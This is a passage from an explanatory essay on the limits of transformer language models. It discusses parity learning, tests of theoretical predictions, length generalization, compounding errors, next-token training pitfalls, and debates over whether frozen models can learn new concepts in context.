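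Compiling an algorithm directly can avoid most of the extra computation needed to simulate a processor, but somebody has to know the algorithm first. A general interpreter can run any program but takes at least one token for each step. Even at Percepta's speed, a billion steps would take more than nine hours, while an ordinary processor can do a billion simple operations in about a second.

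## Whether training finds the computations that are possible

An engineer who compiles an algorithm into a transformer already knows the algorithm, but training has to find it using only data and gradient descent, the usual method of making small, repeated changes to the weights. Gradient descent can miss a computation even when suitable weights exist. Researchers have studied this failure most closely with parity, the task of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

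### Parity

The string 10110 has three 1s, so its parity is odd. Changing any one of its bits makes it even.

A transformer that computes the parity of eight-bit strings is easy to design. An attention head that spreads its attention evenly outputs $k/8$ when $k$ of the bits are 1s, and a feed-forward layer can turn the nine possible values into alternating answers of "even" and "odd". In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer that computes parity at every length if its numbers are precise enough, but they couldn't get training to find such a solution. According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), nobody knows whether a single layer is enough.

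Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained a four-layer transformer on eight-bit strings. Only 256 such strings exist, and with the largest training set the network saw each one about 2,000 times. Even so, it didn't memorize the answers. In five runs, it got between 49.7% and 59.1% of a sample of its training examples right, when guessing would get 50%.

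### Why gradient descent misses it

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the problem to how strongly parity depends on every bit. The sensitivity of a function at a string is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped. The average over all strings of length $n$ is

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\#\{\,i : f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\}$$

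where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. For parity the average is $n$, the highest possible. For majority, the task of saying whether more than half of the bits are 1s, it is only about 8 when $n$ is 100, because a single bit matters only if the vote is close.

High sensitivity is a problem because attention takes averages. If a head spreads its attention over 100 bits, flipping one of them changes the average by 0.01, and the network has to turn that into the opposite answer. It can use very large weights, or it can use layer normalization, whose rescaling magnifies small differences when the entries of a vector are nearly equal. But this also magnifies small errors in the weights. For a network $T_\theta$ that outputs +1 or −1, Hahn and Rofin prove that

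$$\lim_{\rho\to 0}\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\;E\big[(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x))^2\big]\;\ge\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{as}_n(T_\theta)}{n}-\delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is a random change of size $\rho$ to the weights, and $\delta$ shrinks rapidly as the network gets wider. For parity, the right-hand side is close to 1. So if the strings are long enough, even a minute change to a perfect parity network raises its average squared error to about 1, which is the error of a network that outputs 0 for every string. For majority the bound is trivial, and transformers learn majority well.

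Gradient descent relies on small improvements, so it has little to guide it if networks close to a solution perform about as badly as those far away. Hahn and Rofin saw signs of this in training on 25-bit strings. In the runs that succeeded, the loss dropped suddenly, and the network became much more fragile at the same moment.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty. If the network writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each answer depends only on the previous answer and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers this way and found that they stayed robust even at lengths of around 300.

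The theorem applies only to very long inputs and to networks in which every position can attend to every other, and it describes the solutions rather than the path that training takes. Since some of Hahn and Rofin's networks did learn 25-bit parity, the failure on eight bits must be partly due to the particular design and training settings that Altabaa and colleagues used.

A newer proof shows how far "very long" can be from practice. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, look at strings with a sensitivity of zero, where no single flip changes the answer. Parity has none. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has at least

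$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

of them at every sufficiently large length $N$, where $D$ is the length of its vectors and $L$ the number of layers. The weights that compute parity at all lengths therefore take up no volume in the space of possible weights. But the same proof applies to the task of reporting the first bit, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths. For vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers, the formula gives about $N^{59}$, which is more than the total number of strings until $N$ reaches about 535, so the guarantee can't hold for shorter inputs.

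Other networks have trouble with parity too. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) considers the parity of an unknown subset of the bits and proves that no standard network trained by gradient descent on the full training set can learn every such function in a polynomial number of steps. This is a worst-case result, and some cases are easy. For example, recurrent networks readily learn the parity of the whole string.

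### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

A theory that explains parity may fail on other tasks. Altabaa and colleagues therefore took seven theories of what transformers can do and worked out what each predicts for 19 tasks, proving new results where the literature had gaps. The tasks include parity and majority, looking up the symbol at a given position, binary addition, matching brackets and finding routes through networks of nodes. Six of the theories are about what a transformer can compute in a single pass, and the seventh, the sensitivity theory, is about learning.

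| Theory | What it predicts a transformer can do | Correct predictions for small transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Track the order of events, but not count in cycles | 15 of 19 |
| AC⁰ | Anything in AC⁰ | 12 of 19 |
| TC⁰ | Anything in TC⁰ | 10 of 19 |
| C-RASP | Count earlier symbols, but not look things up by content | 16 of 19 |
| MPC | What many machines can do in a few rounds of messages | 10 of 19 |
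| BAPO | Tasks that need little information from earlier text | 12 of 19 |
| Sensitivity | Learn functions whose average sensitivity grows more slowly than their input | 6 of 9 |

The scores in the table come from training a transformer of fixed size on inputs of one length, between 8 and 256, and testing it on new inputs of the same length. Altabaa and colleagues also trained transformers on lengths of up to 32 and tested them on lengths of up to 256, with 27 combinations of network size and method of encoding position. Finally, they gave the tasks to five language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning switched off. To compare tasks with different odds of a lucky guess, they rescaled accuracy $a$ by the score $b$ of the best constant answer,

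$$\tilde a=\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

and counted a task as solved at 90%. On a yes-or-no task, this means getting 95% of the answers right.

The k-hop induction task tests whether a network can chain several lookups. In the sequence "d b a d c a", the first hop goes from the final "a" back to the previous "a", then to the symbol after it, "d". The second hop goes from that "d" back to the previous "d", then to the symbol after it, "b".

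| Task | Same length as in training | Trained up to 32, tested up to 256 | Language models without reasoning, length 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Solved at 256 | Solved | Not solved |
| Parity | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved |
| 1-hop induction | Solved at 256 | Solved by 5 of 27 designs | Not solved |
| 2-hop induction | Solved only at 8 | Not solved | Not solved |
| 3-hop induction | Never solved | Not solved | Not solved |

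No theory fits the whole pattern. Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO don't allow attention to average over a whole input, so they wrongly predict that majority is hard. C-RASP allows only averaging with equal weights, so it wrongly predicts that one hop is hard. TC⁰ and MPC predict that parity and all three kinds of induction are easy.

Predictions that a task is hard held up better than predictions that it is easy. In the same-length tests, the seven theories were right in 34 of their 40 predictions of "hard" but only 47 of their 83 predictions of "easy". Part of the gap comes from the choice of tasks, because 11 of the 19 turned out hard. A rule that called everything hard would have been right more often than either TC⁰ or MPC. The rest of the gap arises because "easy" usually means that somebody has designed suitable weights, or only that no theorem rules them out, and neither guarantees that training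 will find them.

Three theories correctly predict that parity is hard, but their reason, that their model of a transformer can't express it, may be wrong. A network that can't fit 256 strings after seeing each of them thousands of times has failed to learn, so Altabaa and colleagues think the sensitivity theory comes closest to the real cause. They also found that small transformers couldn't learn to tell whether a list of connections contains a given one when trained only on the final answer, but could when the training data also marked each connection as a match or not and put the question before the list.

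The language models' performance depended heavily on writing out their reasoning. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to length 128, including parity. The exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition and one lookup task. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the trouble with bracket matching came from the task's unusual answer format.

### A rule with a missing entry

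In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tests whether transformers learn only by interpolation, as failures like these might suggest. Interpolation means predicting new cases from their similarity to examples already seen, and in Gray's test it is certain to give the wrong answer.

The test uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update at once. In Gray's main rule, a cell's new value is the parity of itself and its two neighbors, so the rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three bits. Gray hid one entry by leaving every cell with that pattern out of the loss. Suppose that the hidden pattern is 111, whose correct output is 1. The three most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0. The three patterns that differ in two bits give 1, and 000 gives 0. If each visible pattern votes for its own output, with a weight $w_d$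 that doesn't increase with its distance $d$ from 111, the votes for 1 minus the votes for 0 come to

$$-3w_1+3w_2-w_3\le 0$$

Similarity can therefore never favor the right answer. Gray proves related results for several standard interpolation methods, and every one he tried scored 0%.

A wrong value for the hidden entry at one step leads to wrong values in neighboring cells at the next step, where the training procedure does check the result. Gray trained a two-layer transformer to predict four steps in a row and fed its predicted probabilities back in as the next input, so that training could use an error at a later step to correct the weights behind an earlier prediction. Of 80 runs of 50 passes through the data, 8 recovered the hidden entry. Gray then ran 60 attempts of 220 passes on the patterns that had failed, and 47 succeeded. Some reached 100% accuracy on the hidden entry, and an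 analysis of two of these networks showed that they computed the three-way parity.

On wider rules, which have 32 entries, the transformer succeeded in all ten runs even with eight entries hidden, although the proof about interpolation doesn't cover these rules. When Gray rounded the predictions to 0 or 1 before feeding them back, only one run in ten succeeded on one of the wider rules, and none did when the network predicted a single step.

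This refutes the claim that the transformer architecture can only interpolate. The data did contain indirect evidence of the rule, however. Gray checked that two steps of the automaton determine the hidden outputs, so the network inferred the entry from its effects. He calls the result a proof of possibility and doesn't claim that large language models do the same with ordinary text. His network was also not GPT-style, because each cell could attend to cells on both sides. Its training fed its predicted probabilities back in, which ordinary next-token training doesn't do.

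### New combinations of familiar parts

An older dispute is about combining familiar parts by rule. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the dog". A system that combines symbols by rules is automatically systematic, because the same rule builds both sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that nothing in a neural network guarantees this property, and that a network designed to guarantee it would merely be a way of building a symbol system.

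Compilers such as Tracr show that a transformer can run symbolic programs, but it takes experiments to find out whether training produces anything like one. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks to translate commands into actions, so that "walk twice" became two walking actions. When the test commands were chosen at random, the networks got over 99% right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" only by itself and on other verbs in every kind of combination. These networks got about 1% of commands such as "jump twice" right.

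In a 2023 experiment, Lake and Baroni instead trained a small transformer on a long series of invented miniature languages, each with a few examples, so that it had to practice combining new words. It became about as good at this as people were, but it still failed when the answer had to be longer than those in training. Since the network was an ordinary transformer, its success is evidence against the idea that the architecture prevents systematic behavior. But people don't need this special training to understand "jump twice".

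Gray also ran a test of this kind, in which a small transformer was given four numbers and had to work out which two operations led from the first three to the fourth. It then had to redo the calculation with a fifth number in place of the third. It was trained by ordinary token prediction on 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations, so its training covered each operation but not the missing pair. Across four choices of missing pair, accuracy on that pair ranged from 28% to 73% when the network wrote out the intermediate results, and from 6% to 33% when it didn't. The best interpolation method scored at most 18%.

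These scores are well above zero but below what a system would get if it had learned each operation as a separate, reusable part. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) cites many experiments in which networks had trouble learning to apply several functions in a row, although transformers can easily express this. The jump in difficulty from one hop to two fits this pattern. The paper also cautions that the theorems on such tasks usually show only that some function in a large class is hard to learn, not that a particular one is.

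### Longer problems

A problem can also go beyond the training data by being longer than the training examples. Hahn and Rofin's theorem explains why a transformer that has learned parity on short strings fails on long ones. Unless training finds the exact solution, the remaining error in the weights will cause failures once the strings are long enough. For tasks with low sensitivity, success at longer lengths depends heavily on how the network represents position. Altabaa and colleagues found that no single way of representing position worked for every task. After training on lengths of up to 32, only one design could match brackets of one type at length 256, and it used a marker at the start instead of position vectors.

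*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track a changing state by writing out each step. The tasks include a version of the five-cup problem, which a single pass probably can't solve at every length. Earlier theorems had shown only that suitable weights exist for this problem, not that training can find them.

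How well the skill extends to longer problems depends on the task. If each step turns a dial, only one turn leads from a given position to another, and the network learns to attend sharply to the step it needs. It can then solve problems much longer than those in training. If the network instead tracks one of five objects, many rearrangements move that object from second place to fourth, so other steps also draw some of the network's attention. In that case, the proof covers only problems up to a fixed multiple of the training length. But the network can solve problems of twice its current length, train on its own solutions, and then double the length again, so five rounds multiply the length by 32. The proof is for a very simple network without position vectors, but it shows that further training can raise the length limit left by the first stage.

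Written steps don't always help with longer problems. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) built a collection of more than 23 million logical statements with proofs or refutations that a computer can check. They fine-tuned existing language models on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median, training some to write the proof before answering and others to answer at once. They then asked the models whether statements with longer proofs were true.

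Writing a proof first usually helped models when the statements were varied and their proofs fairly short, but hurt when the statements resembled one another and the proofs were long. On statements about fitting pigeons into too few holes, some of which need exponentially long proofs, models with seven billion weights did up to 50 percentage points worse when they wrote a proof first, and they often didn't finish it. These models had only copied the style of correct proofs, so Tong and colleagues caution against applying the result to models trained on their own reasoning with reinforcement learning.

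### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that long outputs are bound to fail in any model that writes one token at a time. Let $e_t$ be the chance that token $t$ makes the answer wrong beyond repair, given that everything before it was acceptable. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct})=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t)$$

This is just the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities. LeCun assumed that the risk is the same at every token and independent of the others, which gives

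$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. To have a 90% chance of producing 10,000 tokens without a fatal error, a model can make at most about one such error per 95,000 tokens.

The result changes a lot if errors aren't independent. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its problems and makes a fatal error on 2% of tokens in the other half. Its average error rate per token is still 1%, but it gets about half of the 1,000-token answers right. Errors may also occur mainly at a few decisions, such as the choice of method, while most tokens only carry out those decisions. This helps only if the number of decisions grows more slowly than the length of the answer. An answer that depends on ten decisions, each with a 5% risk of a fatal error, has a 60% chance of being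 right whether it has 100 tokens or 10,000. With a hundred such decisions, the chance is less than 1%.

The formula also leaves out repair. Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability $e$ at each token, and a model on the wrong track finds and fixes its mistake with probability $r$. The chance $p_t$ of being on the right track then follows

$$p_{t+1}=(1-e)\,p_t+r\,(1-p_t),\qquad p_t\to\frac{r}{e+r}$$

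With $e$ at 1% and $r$ at 10%, this settles at 91% however long the answer gets. LeCun could fairly reply that his $e$ already covers only errors the model can't recover from. But then $e$ can't be estimated from the error rate on single tokens, because that rate also includes mistakes the model can correct later in its answer.

Whether models repair their mistakes depends partly on training. When a model is trained on existing text, it predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, but in use it predicts from its own output. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how this mismatch, called exposure bias, can make one mistake lead to many more. Reinforcement learning reduces the mismatch because it trains the model on its own output. The large gains that gpt-oss-120b made from longer reasoning are hard to explain if the risk per token is fixed. The unfinished pigeonhole proofs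 show that long outputs can still go badly wrong. But the formula doesn't show that failure is inevitable, and it would apply equally to a person who wrote a long proof without checking it.

### When correct text teaches the wrong lesson

LeCun's argument is about using a trained model, but Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, found a problem that arises during training. Their task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central node. The model receives all the connections in random order, along with the center and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the center to the goal.

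Suppose one arm runs from the center through D and E to the goal F. Once the model is given D, it can find E by looking up which node follows D, and it can find F in the same way. Only the choice of D depends on where the goal is. In training, the model's input always contains the correct earlier nodes, so it can predict every node after D without planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

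The cheat leaves the model with too little to learn from. To choose D, the model would have to trace the arm back from F through E, which takes several lookups in a row. Learning to predict E and F could have taught it the individual lookups, but the cheat already predicts those tokens perfectly. That leaves only the choice of D to learn from. With five arms, a model that guesses D at random has a loss of $\ln 5\approx1.61$ on that token and almost none on the others. At test time it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end, so it is right about one time in five.

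Two other findings fit this account. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) relates the task to parity because changing the one token that names the goal changes the whole path. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) found that transformers often fail to learn complex features similar to parity when the data contain a shortcut.

Changing the objective can remove the failure without changing the basic architecture. Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the earlier nodes of the answer during training, so the cheat no longer worked, and some models then learned the task. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this remedy didn't work consistently. Later methods did better:

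- *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that a model solves the task reliably if it learns to predict missing tokens from both earlier and later ones.
- Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models to predict several future tokens at once. These models beat next-token training on path-finding, number puzzles and logic problems. For a simplified two-layer transformer, the researchers also proved that this training leads the network to attend to the goal first and trace the path backward.
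- *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a method that trains the network to predict its own next internal state. It solved close to 100% of the star graphs in every layout tested.
- *Thinking into the Future* (2026) feeds the network's internal states back in for several steps before it commits to a token, which improved results on mazes and Sudoku.

Some of these methods have drawbacks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* found that models trained to predict several tokens at once became noticeably worse at predicting the next one. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) warns that models that do better on such tasks may still rely on shortcuts.

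The star graph task is a counterexample, though a narrow one, to the idea that next-token prediction will teach a transformer any task it can express. The model has to name the first node without writing any intermediate steps. The task becomes easy if the model may write the path backward from the goal, because each node on an arm has only one predecessor. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) attributes the failure to the training objective rather than the architecture, and cites evidence that the internal states of ordinary language models contain information about several upcoming tokens.

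### Predicting a text and producing it

Predicting a text can take abilities that writing it did not, so the objection that a model trained on human text can at best imitate its writers is mistaken. Someone who writes "The prime factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97" may have started with the two primes and multiplied them. A model that predicts the sentence from left to right is given the product first and has to factor it. If "89" is one token, a model that gave equal probability to each of the 25 primes below 100 would have a loss of about 3.2 on it, while a model that could factor would have almost none. The loss therefore rewards the ability to factor.

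Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. A research paper reports the outcome of an experiment that its authors couldn't foresee, and a poet may work for an hour on a line that the model has to predict with one forward pass per token. A perfect predictor would need to know far more than any single author, so the training task can reward abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the text.

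But training may not produce an ability even if the task rewards it. The loss would also fall if the model could factor products of two 300-digit primes, but nobody expects gradient descent to find a way to do that. A network with limited capacity will reduce its loss more by learning common patterns that take little computation to predict than by learning rare ones that take an enormous amount. Similarly, a brain that predicts what its eyes will see next has a task with no upper limit on the abilities that would help, but most people never discover a law of physics.

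## Whether a trained model can learn new concepts

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so a model in use can learn only through its text and activations, which researchers call in-context learning. Continual learning means lasting growth in knowledge and skill after release, and it is the missing ability that critics of transformers cite most often.

A chatbot can easily learn new information about a familiar kind of thing, such as the name of a user's colleague. Learning a new concept is harder, because it has to understand sentences that it couldn't before and then reason with them.

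### Why a frozen network might not keep learning

In 2020 Byrnes doubted that a GPT could master an idea from one good explanation, and in March 2026 he made a more precise argument. He starts with systems that clearly learn as they act: the deep Q-network that DeepMind trained on Atari games in 2013, AlphaZero, and the human brain. Each has one rule for choosing its next action and another for permanently changing its weights so that later actions are better. These systems can start from almost nothing and discover strategies that nobody showed them.

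Now suppose that a transformer watches a deep Q-network learn the game Breakout over a million steps, and is trained to predict its next move. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes expects it to play about as well as the player it watched, but not to go on improving as the Q-network would. His reasoning has four steps:

1. The Q-network improves by changing its weights, and each change builds on the ones before.
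2. The frozen transformer can't change its weights, so it has to reproduce the effect of all those changes with its activations alone.
3. An ideal imitator that considered every possible program would eventually find the Q-network's learning rule. Training a transformer only searches among the computations that a transformer can perform.
4. In practice, the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm does over millions of steps is to run it and really change the weights. A system that does this is no longer just imitating a learner.

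Byrnes says the same about imitating people. A language model can imitate someone who knows no category theory, and someone who has studied it for a month, because both kinds of people have written text. He doesn't think it can imitate the years a person spends building up a field that isn't in the training text. He argues that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the next twenty years of becoming an expert, and that no prompt could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

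His argument is about what a network can do once its weights are fixed. He doesn't conclude that language models are stupid or that they could never lead to superintelligence. He expects somebody to invent real continual learning sooner or later, as a program that explicitly updates weights.

Some experiments seem to contradict him. In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained transformers on the full learning histories of game-playing agents, from clumsy beginnings to good play. The transformers then got better at new tasks as they gained experience, even though their weights were frozen. Byrnes objects that the new tasks were so similar to the old ones that the model may only have had to work out which variant it was facing, without having learned how to explore an unfamiliar task.

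A fair test would cut off the training histories before the teacher reached its best play, then check whether the student went on to overtake it. A reader offered Byrnes a later paper as an example of a student overtaking its teacher, but withdrew the claim after it emerged that the student had probably seen better play than the graph showed. Another system, OmniRL, was trained on randomly generated decision problems and then adapted to quite different ones. This is better evidence of a general learning method, although OmniRL didn't outperform a conventional algorithm trained separately on each problem.

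### The linear algebra test

Byrnes also proposes a thought experiment. A language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, along with everything that depends on it. The model is then given one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that it would fail to answer them and couldn't extend the subject either.

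A small example shows what the model would have to do. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns a pair of numbers $(x,y)$ into $(2x+y,\;x+2y)$. For most pairs, this changes the ratio of the two numbers. An eigenvector is a pair that the matrix only multiplies by some number:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=3\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=1\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

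A model that knows school algebra could check both equations. It could also work out step by step what (1, 0) becomes after we apply the matrix ten times, but someone who understands eigenvectors can use a shortcut. The pair (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). Ten applications multiply the first part by $3^{10}=59{,}049$ and leave the second part unchanged, so the answer is (29,525, 29,524).

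To find the shortcut, a learner has to combine three ideas: what an eigenvector is, that a matrix acts on the parts of a sum separately, and that two eigenvectors can make up any other pair. Linear algebra consists of many such ideas that build on one another. Byrnes points out that a typical textbook sentence connects one unfamiliar concept to another, so to a newcomer it is "unintelligible gobbledygook". A human student's brain changes as she studies, so after a few weeks the same sentence makes sense to her and she can use it to learn the next one.

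Nobody has run this experiment, and a failure would be hard to interpret. Removing everything that depends on linear algebra would also remove much of statistics, computer graphics and quantum mechanics, so the model might fail because it was worse at mathematics in general.

Byrnes says his prediction fits what people observe. AI companies spend billions of dollars on training data, and some people who do very original work report that models fall back on familiar concepts. He also cited a view among mathematicians that AI hadn't produced useful new conceptual frames. That evidence has weakened. In May 2026, an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture, and the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers the result a genuine conceptual advance, though one that drew on existing ideas.

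### Notes, cached activations and fresh eyes

Several readers replied that a transformer doesn't have to do all its learning in a single pass. It can write notes and read them later, and it keeps the keys and values of earlier positions in its cache. Suppose the model works out what a matrix is and writes a clear explanation. When it processes the explanation, its lower layers may form a useful representation of the idea and store it in the cache. The model can use that representation at every later token, so the cache serves the same purpose as weight changes in a brain. Reinforcement learning could also train a model to write explanations that suit its own lower layers, to try several of them, and to detect when it hasn't understood something.

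Byrnes answers that the model's notes are just more text, so the textbooks and notes together form an extended textbook. Each time the model produces a token, it has one pass to make sense of this text, and it does so "with fresh eyes" because its weights haven't changed. He doesn't think any text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that was never trained on linear algebra.

Byrnes's comparison with an extended textbook is accurate even though the model, because of its cache, doesn't start again at every token. The software computes the entries in the cache from the text, using the same fixed weights. The cache saves an enormous amount of computation, but if the software deleted it and processed the whole text again, it would get the same entries, apart from rounding.

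The notes may still be useful. A textbook author doesn't know which ideas a particular reader finds easy, whereas a model can try out explanations on itself. Notes can also include results, which a reader can use without understanding how somebody found them. Byrnes grants that a model could follow written instructions mechanically, as the theorems about chains of thought imply, but he doesn't count this as understanding and doubts that it would be practical. His objection therefore concerns what training can find and what is practical to run, rather than what a transformer can express.

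### How much can pass from one token to the next

Byrnes says that allowing 10,000 passes with a chain of thought instead of one wouldn't change his argument. We can check what the extra passes add. In a network with 96 layers, each token goes through the layers in order, and the next token can't start until the model has chosen the last one. Writing 10,000 tokens therefore gives

$$96\times10{,}000=960{,}000$$

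layer steps in sequence. Without writing, there would be only 96, however long the textbook was.

The chosen token is still the only way back from the top layer to the bottom. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it carries at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000\approx16.6\text{ bits}$$

so 10,000 tokens carry about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. GPT-3 uses vectors of 12,288 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one such vector takes up about 197,000 bits, more than all 10,000 tokens together. Ordinary prose carries even less than the maximum, because many of its words are predictable.

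Far more information passes through the cache. For every token, a network of GPT-3's size stores a key and a value of 12,288 numbers each in all 96 layers:

$$2\times12{,}288\times96\approx2.36\text{ million numbers}$$

The cache takes up about 4.7 megabytes per token, or 47 gigabytes for 10,000 tokens. The network's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes, so the cache would be as large as the weights at about 74,000 tokens. Newer models store much less because they share keys and values between heads. In both kinds of model, later tokens can use a result from layer 60 only in layer 61 and above.

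Suppose that each new idea takes ten layers to work out from the previous one. A 96-layer model that doesn't write anything can then stack nine ideas before it runs out of layers. To go further, it has to put the ninth idea into words and recover it from those words near the bottom of the network. If recovering the idea takes five layers, 91 remain, which is enough for nine more ideas. If it takes 90, the model gains almost nothing by writing. The two sides disagree mainly about how many layers this recovery takes. The readers think that a good explanation in familiar terms could keep the number small, while Byrnes thinks that no explanation could do so for a subject like linear algebra. Changing the weights would certainly make the number small if training put the new idea into the lower layers.

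The same kind of calculation applies to the Breakout example, assuming a small game-playing network with five layers and a million weights. One update requires a forward and a backward pass, or about ten layer steps, so a million updates take about ten million layer steps. The transformer would perform that many sequential steps in about 104,000 tokens, which is easily feasible. But writing out the network's million 16-bit weights once would take about 960,000 tokens, and doing so after every update would take nearly a trillion.

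Copying the learning process exactly is therefore hopeless, but it may not be necessary. A one-sentence note can record a good Breakout player's strategy of digging a tunnel at one side of the wall and sending the ball behind it, though the timing of the paddle is much harder to put into words. We don't know how much of an expert's understanding of a concept like the eigenvector would fit into notes.

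One way to relax the limit is to feed the top layer's output back into the bottom layer along with the next token, as Wang and colleagues did. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that the weights in such a network would only need to contain a method of learning, and the activations would come to hold the new concepts. But this feedback changes the architecture, so the network would no longer be a GPT-style transformer.

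### In-context learning as learning

The evidence on how well models learn from their context is mixed. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but that only experiments can show how well it works. In a large set of tests, he varied the examples and the wording of prompts and took memorization into account. As the number of examples grew, the choice of model and the style of the prompt mattered less. But the models were picking up regularities in the prompt, and their accuracy fell when the test cases came from a different distribution than the examples, especially with chain-of-thought prompting. Their accuracy also varied between tasks that are formally similar. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is not a robust way of learning.

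Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, got a more encouraging result by training for in-context learning directly. Their model has 300 million weights and never saw any human text in training. They wrote a program that creates random artificial "languages", each a small network of 8 to 32 connected quantities that change over time and produce a stream of bytes. Every training sequence came from a new language, so the model couldn't memorize any of them. To predict the next byte $b$, it had to infer from the context $c$, the bytes so far, which language $L$ it was reading. The best possible prediction is

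$$P(b\mid c)=\sum_{L}P(L\mid c)\,P(b\mid L,c)$$

which averages the predictions of all possible languages, giving more weight to those that fit the text so far.

The researchers then froze the weights and gave the model Wikipedia articles in six real languages. A model that assigns every byte value the same probability needs eight bits to encode each byte. After a million bytes of context, about as long as 200,000 English words, the frozen model needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. It also learned to continue a sequence of numerals, including the carries, and to predict several mathematical sequences. A frozen network can therefore learn the structure of something absent from its training data.

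This learning was slow and limited. After 8,192 examples of comparing two three-digit numbers, the model was right 97% of the time if one number was twice the other, but only 68% of the time if they were close. It did no better than guessing on the binary digits of π, even after a million of them, although a short program can generate them. This fits another of Byrnes's points, that inference from context can only find hypotheses the network can already represent. Predicting the bytes of English is also much easier than understanding a textbook. The network isn't a pure GPT-style transformer, because 15 of its 20 layers use a form of attention that carries a running state from one position to the next.

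### Models that stop before a discovery

Researchers can withhold a concept from a model by training it only on text written before the concept existed, which saves them from searching the data for every trace of it. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and checking whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

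Hassabis's test would require a model to invent a theory, whereas Byrnes's experiment would only require it to learn one from textbooks. Many students learn general relativity, but very few physicists could have invented it. So a model could fail Hassabis's test and still be as intelligent as nearly everyone, but a model that couldn't learn from any textbook would lack an ability that ordinary students have.

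Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, predicts that language models will fail to invent such theories. He distinguishes deduction, which applies a rule to a case, from induction, which finds a rule from many cases, and abduction, which proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. He concludes that Einstein needed abduction, because Einstein had too little data for induction and nobody can deduce the premises of a new theory. Zahavy thinks a language model could derive the consequences of Einstein's premises but is "structurally incapable" of proposing them. He thinks it would need a model of the physical world built from more than text.

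The historical part of the argument is convincing, because Einstein had too little data for counting patterns to have been enough. But this doesn't establish the structural claim that a transformer can only count patterns. Gray's small transformer, for example, inferred a missing rule from its indirect effects when every similar case pointed to the wrong answer, though that is still very far from discovering general relativity.

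The independent researcher Michael Hla has tried a version of Hassabis's test with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a report in *Nature*, Hla gave the model descriptions of experiments that classical physics couldn't explain, as well as Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model didn't develop it, and most of its other answers just imitated the style of old physics texts.

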